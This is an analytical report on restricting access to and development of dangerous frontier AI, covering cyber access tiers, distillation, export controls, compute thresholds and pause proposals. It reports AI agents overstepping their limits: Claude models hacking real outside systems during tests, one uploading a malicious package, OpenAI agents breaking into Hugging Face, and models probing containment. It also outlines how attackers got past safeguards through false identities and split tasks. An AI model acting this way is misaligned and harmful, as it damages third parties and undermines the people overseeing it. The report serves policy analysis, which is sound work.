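| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls | The riskiest authorised tests | Up to 25 |
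| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same as Anthropic's Defense tier | Chosen by the customer's administrator |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced test attacks and research into flaws | Chosen by the customer's administrator |

Anthropic vets applicants for its top tier together with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The same government's defence department has excluded Anthropic as a security risk.

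Since April, Anthropic has begun letting independent researchers apply for its newest Mythos models, and it aims to answer within two days. OpenAI has moved partly in the opposite direction: it still admits individuals to its lower tier, but that tier no longer loosens the safeguards on its newest models. Loosening them requires Red approval, and businesses need a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model.

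Some customers can get a model's results without direct access to it. Since August 2026, large companies have been able to use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5 scans their own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The user can't ask the model to write an attack, and a person must approve each repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest part because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model. This arrangement would also suit a hospital or water company that needs its software fixed and has no staff who could use an exploit.

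### Biology, and Google's approach

Approval for security work does not relax Anthropic's filters on biology. Life scientists can get access to Mythos through the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in August 2025, offering a less restricted version of GPT-5 to vetted institutions working in fields such as biodefence.

Google has limited some specialised models to approved users. In 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organisations for research. It gives the trained parameters of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, only to academics who apply and agree to non-commercial terms. Because these academics have their own copies, Google can't monitor each use or switch the model off.

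### How outsiders get past the limits

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But finding them is getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a general way past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, though that is still little time for a government or a well-funded group.

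Before Fable 5 came out, the institute, the US government and several private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic expects someone eventually will. It aims to make such methods difficult to find and to quickly stop people who use them, which is why it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says British and American government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's classifiers both before and after release.

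Some users lie about who they are. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and split the job into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts. Requiring proof of identity and employment would have made the lie harder to sustain, though a government can set up a real company to pass these checks.

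People can avoid identity checks by stealing someone else's access. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen credentials to reach its AI services and selling the access to people who made harmful images. The Mythos breach began with a legitimate account. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of a private online chat group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that access to find the model. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later.

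David Lindner, a security executive quoted in that article, said the leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Anthropic's later limits would still give 5,000 people access if 200 organisations each filled the 25 places that the top tier allows. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 39%. If each person's chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be above 99%.

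The companies have since made stolen credentials harder to use. Anthropic's top two tiers require phishing-resistant logins and background checks. Organisations applying to any of its three tiers must confirm that they replace access keys at least every seven days. OpenAI gave individual users until September 1, 2026 to set up a physical security key. By default, OpenAI accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has registered.

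Vetting customers offers no protection when the model does harm without a malicious user. In August 2026 OpenAI was investigating how its own agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Two employees said the agents broke in with the help of a message board they had set up to share information about flaws.

### Excluding people by nationality or owner

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. Most consumer accounts do not record nationality, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they now needed to check it, in a client note titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos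 5*.

Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had turned up only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with technical evidence.

The government let selected organisations back into Mythos about two weeks later (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). It dropped the licence requirement on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Public access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order, a gap that Bove (2026) rounds to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. None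 of the rules on facial recognition or spyware worked as quickly, but this order also cut off every American customer it was not meant to cover.

By September 2025, Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China and some other countries, but Chinese firms could still get it through subsidiaries elsewhere. That month, Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from those countries, wherever the company operates. It argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

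Ownership is easier to verify than intent because company registers often list shareholders, but it is also easy to rearrange. An investor can hold 49% to avoid majority ownership, or a firm can buy access through a reseller with no visible connection to it.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company that cannot get a rival's stronger model can still train its own model on the rival model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

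In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic said it linked the accounts through shared network addresses and other technical traces. Reviewing accounts one at a time would have missed much of the activity. Closing the accounts stopped further copying but could not recover the answers the companies already had.

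On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

People disagree about how much distillation explains China's progress. Reuters's November 2026 report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* cites an unnamed American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Each source has an interest in its answer, since the American official's version supports tighter controls and the others' version credits Chinese engineers.

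The amount of copied text doesn't show how much distillation helped. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. At a generous 2,000 tokens (word fragments) each, they would total 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. But a small amount of well-chosen text can teach a model a method. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an existing model on just 1,000 worked problems with reasoning copied from a Google model, and it became much better at competition mathematics. The model they started with, made by Alibaba, was already capable, and a developer without such a model would have gained much less from the same examples. This fits the view that distillation is one factor among several.

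### DeepSeek on government phones

Governments have found it much easier to keep a Chinese model away from their own staff. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state devices, and Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. These user bans are mainly meant to stop officials' data from reaching a Chinese company, so they leave everyone else free to use the model.

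Bans on a particular chatbot on government devices are easy to check because the government owns the devices. An IT department can list the apps on every work phone and block the chatbot's website on its network, without judging why anyone wanted to use it. Officials also have little reason to cheat, since they can often use another chatbot, whereas a detective who can't run a face search may have no substitute.

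The bans do little about officials who use DeepSeek on their own phones. They may also miss DeepSeek's models inside other products, because the company publishes the models and an American firm can run them on its own servers. A list of apps would not reveal this use, but the data would not go to DeepSeek either, so the bans would still serve their main purpose. Italy went further in January 2025, when its privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people can get around a national block with software that makes them appear to be abroad.

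### How much do the biology limits buy?

Limiting access to a model's biology capabilities is worthwhile only if the model would help someone cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic code.

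Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that models of that generation did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only nine people finished, so the trial could not measure a moderate effect on the completion rate. By a rough calculation, if AI had truly doubled that rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The trial also did not test people with some training, who could probably make more use of the advice.

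Companies have since judged newer models more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as reaching the company's lower biological and chemical threshold, which concerns help with existing weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests behind such judgments would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

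These assessments do not contradict the trial, because they cover models more than a year newer, and a model can reach a company's threshold without being shown to help a novice succeed. A company may apply stronger safeguards because it can't rule out that a model would give serious help. The trial would have to be repeated with current models to show how much the limits now prevent. Until then, restricting detailed help with dangerous pathogens seems reasonable, because the harm could be enormous and relatively few people need that help for their work. Checks on DNA orders add protection at a later stage against people who want to cause harm.

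### What defenders did with their head start

In cybersecurity, a model can find a flaw and write working code to exploit it, so an attacker doesn't also have to succeed at laboratory work. This makes restricting access easier to justify, but the restriction works only until someone offers a similar model without it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, June 2026) predicted that many companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

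OpenAI also decided to restrict its model. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos as "fear-based marketing". By August, OpenAI was delaying its own model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. In September, the company said it would limit access to Astra's advanced cyber features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

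Glasswing's partners used the time to look for flaws and reported at least 129,000 verified ones between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have so far received a high or critical severity rating. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

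Repairs have been much slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger after seven months. The ledger listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had fixes. The ledger can't include every repair, because Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone. Large companies can fix their own products without telling anyone. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who have to check each report before they can act on it.

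Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It has begun offering free scans to open-source projects and promised $35 million in credits for securing their software. More scanning could lengthen the queue of repairs unless the funding also pays people to check and install them. The head start has helped well-staffed companies most, and volunteer maintainers may mainly have received a longer list of problems to fix.

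### Defenders left outside

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members. Anthropic narrowed that gap in October by opening the lower tier to applications, but each approval still takes paperwork. It also warned that high demand was pushing Red Team tier reviews past their two-week target.

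Defenders who do not apply, or who are rejected, are subject to the filters. Axios reported in August that many were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic says many Fable users have complained that its safeguards are too broad. Even approved users get some refusals for permitted work.

The rules also favour established firms. Certificates, background checks and company-owned devices are routine at a bank but expensive for a two-person business. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let clients write their own requests to the model. OpenAI likewise bars approved customers from sharing their access, but it has let companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into security products. Small organisations may get protection by buying these products,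 but only from companies OpenAI chose.

Supporters of wider access can fairly argue that these checks burden honest people most, since a criminal can avoid them with a stolen account or an unrestricted model. This argument gets stronger as good unrestricted models appear. Refusing a few honest defenders may prevent serious attacks while a dangerous ability is rare, but once attackers can download something similar, it mostly leaves those defenders with worse tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they intend to widen access, but OpenAI still offers its newest models with fewer refusals only to approved organisations. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in free software has to use an older OpenAI model or apply to Anthropic.

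## Can the building or release of a dangerous frontier capability be restricted?

Governments can make it harder to build the most advanced AI models, and a company can slow the spread of a dangerous ability by not publishing a model that has it. Neither measure can keep the ability scarce for long, because reproducing what a leading model does gets cheaper every year. Unlike vetting customers, limits on building can also prevent harm that a model does without any malicious user.

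### Laws that count operations

A law on dangerous models has to define which models it covers. Legislators have mostly used compute thresholds, because a developer can estimate before training starts how many operations it will take, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until people test it.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What follows for a model above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes a "systemic risk", so the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
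| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, and must also publish a safety framework if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties to California's |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10²⁵ | The government could block the most dangerous models |

None of the three state laws, including Illinois's, stops a company from training a larger model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The state is setting up a system of approved auditors, but developers don't have to use them.

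The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state ways to check their claims, so legislators should have better evidence when they write stricter rules.

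Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October 2026, goes further. It would let the government block a model, but only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

### Why the thresholds wear out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and public estimates had usually been too high, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, according to *backslashN's Shortform* by backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong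 user. California law also counts those operations.

A reply to that post pointed out that if only "most" models are below the threshold, the largest could still be above it. SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if it had trained just one such model, but the company would not have to give the state a transparency report on the smaller ones. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating the company instead of the model.

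The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later. The table converts these figures into Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming each runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

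| Years later | Operations for the same result | H100 chips needed for a 100-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | $640,000 |

On these assumptions, a result that now needs 10²⁶ operations would drop below the European threshold in about 15 months. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as risky, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. But to keep covering one particular ability, a threshold would have to fall sixfold each year, and within three years it would cover any company with $640,000 to spend.

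David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, has criticized even the 10²⁵ threshold, saying it would impose costs on smaller developers and is about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the gap is less than tenfold for most Claude models. Sacks made a better point in an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), where he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million at the same rental price, which a well-funded startup can already afford. As chips get cheaper, the threshold will cover a growing number of harmless models, and as algorithms improve, more capable models will fall below it.

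Regulators could instead measure what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw several drawbacks in using loss. For example, reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and doesn't affect this loss, so it could make a model much better at hacking while the company stayed within the limit.

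Tests of specific abilities avoid this problem but are becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the nonprofit METR found that the abilities most useful for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. METR is one of the main groups a regulator would ask to measure them.

### Chips are easier to count than models

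Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and a large computing cluster is difficult to hide. Since October 2022 the United States has used this to limit China's supply of advanced chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the limit, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on how many chips could go to China relative to American sales. The change did not cover Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

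Smugglers have supplied part of the difference. Grunewald and Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little enforcers know about the smuggling. If the median is right and the chips were as fast as H100s, a developer with all of them could have done nearly five runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

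Renting chips abroad is simpler for Chinese companies than smuggling them in. Export controls apply to where a chip is shipped, so these companies have generally been able to train models on chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted to extend the controls to remote access. Cloud companies would then have to establish who their customers really are, and Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned firms has already shown how easily companies can rearrange their ownership.

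Export controls can still hold back a rival at the frontier even if some chips get past them. A developer that has to smuggle or rent its chips pays more and gets fewer. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety.

Kaplan's figures are a bigger problem for treaties that would rely on monitoring chips. One plan would allow publication of better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN worries that unmonitored computers may soon be large enough for dangerous use, or may be already. Vaynman and Volpe expected inspectors to struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI, but cheaper training could leave inspectors unable even to find the buildings they need to inspect.

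### Publishing a model's weights

A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with two models on the day of the June 2026 export order. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the order cited "undefined national security concerns". The same order would not have stopped people from using a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

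Vetting the people who receive a model's weights doesn't reliably stop the weights from spreading. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also gives little protection after release. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) showed that most of the safety training could be removed from a later Meta model for less than $200.

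The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. The overall lag is a poor guide to any particular danger, since a model can lag on most tests and match the leaders on one. Still, a company that withholds a new ability can expect months, perhaps a year, before someone publishes something comparable.

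In July 2026 the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models, partly out of concern about Chinese ones. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, and most of the industry signed. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined only after people noticed they were missing. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign and denied wanting a ban. Masnick accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

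Open weights let a hospital keep its data on its own machines and let outside researchers study a model. They also give small firms an alternative to a few large suppliers. An American ban would take these benefits from American developers first, because it would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. It could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, but it couldn't stop a criminal abroad from downloading one. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

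A ban makes more sense for a model that is well ahead of everything already public. The government would have to test the model before release, because a release can't be reversed. It would give up months of public benefit to gain months of preparation.

### A moving frontier and a fixed ability

Toner distinguishes two things a government might try to control. A frontier target is whatever models are most advanced at a given time, so it changes as models improve. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Restrictions on expensive chips suit frontier targets because the most advanced models need enormous clusters, but they suit fixed-capability targets only briefly. Toner notes that within a couple of years, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

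In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for keeping AI that could help with mass-casualty attacks away from terrorists, much as governments try to keep nuclear material from them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. Under their plan, governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping attackers.

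The case for restricting the building or release of a capability is strongest where a single attack could kill thousands of people. A terrorist group may not care about retaliation, so punishing attackers afterwards offers little protection. A restriction that stopped most groups and delayed the rest by several years would still be valuable.

Toner accepts the danger but thinks an indefinite restriction would become both more intrusive and less effective. She compares it to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until a government has to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability is also shrinking. If a dangerous model needed 800 chips, inspectors could look for data centres, but if it needed eight, they would have to look in homes and offices.

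Toner would instead treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies would use this time to prepare, for example by protecting power and water systems or screening DNA orders. They could lengthen it by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner says that when she presses people who argue for nonproliferation, many want something similar, with a delay of a year or two and early access to the new abilities for defenders.

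It is harder to tell whether defenders can use the time a restriction gives them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave them a head start of several months, but volunteer maintainers fixed few of the flaws it found. Preparations against a pandemic, such as stockpiling masks or developing a universal flu vaccine, would take much longer. Toner admits that her strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together. A longer restriction would help in that case, but fast progress also makes restrictions stop working sooner.

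Toner's argument also does not cover AI systems that escape human control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

### When there is no malicious user

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

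No user ban would have prevented this, because the testers were allowed to use the models and had a legitimate purpose. A ban on hacking would apply to the company afterwards, but a penalty cannot deter the model itself. A rule that takes effect at public release can also come too late, since a developer may test a model for months before that. The useful rules require the developer, for example, to isolate test machines from the internet and have somebody else check the isolation.

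Existing law on damages can deal with harms of the size seen so far, which a company can pay for and repair. It offers much less protection if a model does something irreversible.

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California decided that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

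Newsom then changed his position. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures, and ordered officials to speed up the state's new audit laws. In November the officials recommended independent testing at every stage, including training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also recommended giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

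These are not yet law, and companies would probably contest the shutdown power most. Anthropic told Newsom in October that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc 2026). A judge would protect companies from a mistaken or political order, but the state's recommendation is meant for emergencies, when waiting for a hearing could be dangerous. Moses also notes that a federal task force is already challenging state AI laws.

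### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that the company's strongest models keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

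Only OpenAI had to comply with the pause, and it decided when to stop and when to resume. If a team had kept training, the public would have learned of it only from the company or a leak. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in mid-November, six weeks after the pause ended. Because no one outside OpenAI controlled the pause, it is weak evidence that a company would accept a longer one that its rivals did not share.

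The pause does show that a leading company can halt its most important work without collapsing. It was also tied to a fault that engineers could fix, unlike the 2014 pause on virus research, which lasted more than three years, until a policy was ready. Anthropic has held back too. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a delay to training there in November.

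### Amodei's plan for the leading companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposes a federal law to slow frontier AI development without stopping it. The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

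The law would bind frontier developers in the United States, and the evaluators would find most breaches. Anthropic has already given six METR staff employee-like access. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Evaluators should find a waiting period easier to check than a limit on a model's abilities, because the company's systems record when staff first use a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and what they use their chips for.

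*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, describes how an auditor might check the last of these. Each company would log every job on its chips, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. The company would then move chips from improving its models to other work, such as serving customers. In the paper's example, the share of computing power used to improve models falls from about two-thirds to 20%.

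A company could cheat by labelling a training run as customer service. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could evade their basic method, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year. Larsen and Dean (2026), the blog version, says this is most likely not enough and proposes using the year to set up a more durable system.

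The main criticism concerns who benefits. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to hurt its rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A statute with outside evaluators partly answers this objection because Amodei would not enforce it, though his company is helping to write it.

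Other critics doubt the danger. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that when Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement in June, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Another critic in the article said that AI writing more code showed only that it was helpful. Progress since then has weakened that view but does not show how near full automation is. Mowshowitz, who worries about the danger more than most, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

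The plan also gives anyone outside it an advantage. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly rate, a rival that kept working during a 90-day wait would become about 1.6 times as efficient. Some of that gain would come from ideas that spread to everyone, so the waiting company would lose less of its lead than that. It would still have reason to resist unless its American competitors were also waiting and Chinese developers were far enough behind.

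### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed it.

The bill would bind everyone in the country who develops advanced AI, not just a few large companies. Enforcing it would depend on testing systems for the listed traits, which METR finds increasingly hard to do well. Listing precursors makes sense because a government that waited for superintelligence might then be unable to act. But a ban that lists earlier warning signs also covers a larger number of ordinary systems. Reason magazine made that objection in the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).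 Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

Amodei objects that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since an authoritarian state might build the technology first. Supporters of a halt respond by proposing an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, with inspectors tracking chips to check compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems. Toner is pessimistic about using chips to stop terrorists, but thinks controls built into chips might one day help verify such a deal.

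Restricting the building or release of a dangerous frontier capability is more practical than keeping one ability from spreading forever, because it targets the frontier. It would still need a limit on training operations that is low enough to have an effect. Going by Kaplan's figures, a limit of 10²⁶ would probably have allowed most of this year's Claude models, so negotiators would have to set it much lower and keep lowering it. A limit on research would be harder to check than one on training, since a new algorithm can be a few pages of mathematics.

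### Withholding a discovery

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

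Only the two companies and the officials they told have to keep the method secret, and they are few enough for that to be possible. A breach would become known if someone published the method, but it might go unnoticed if a spy used it to read encrypted messages and kept quiet. The larger risk is that somebody else finds the same method. Two companies found it separately within months of each other, so a third team with a similar model may well find it too. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

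The decision therefore closely fits Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics, so defenders know to switch to those. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Banks, hospitals and small firms may need longer. Switching also does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and could decrypt later.

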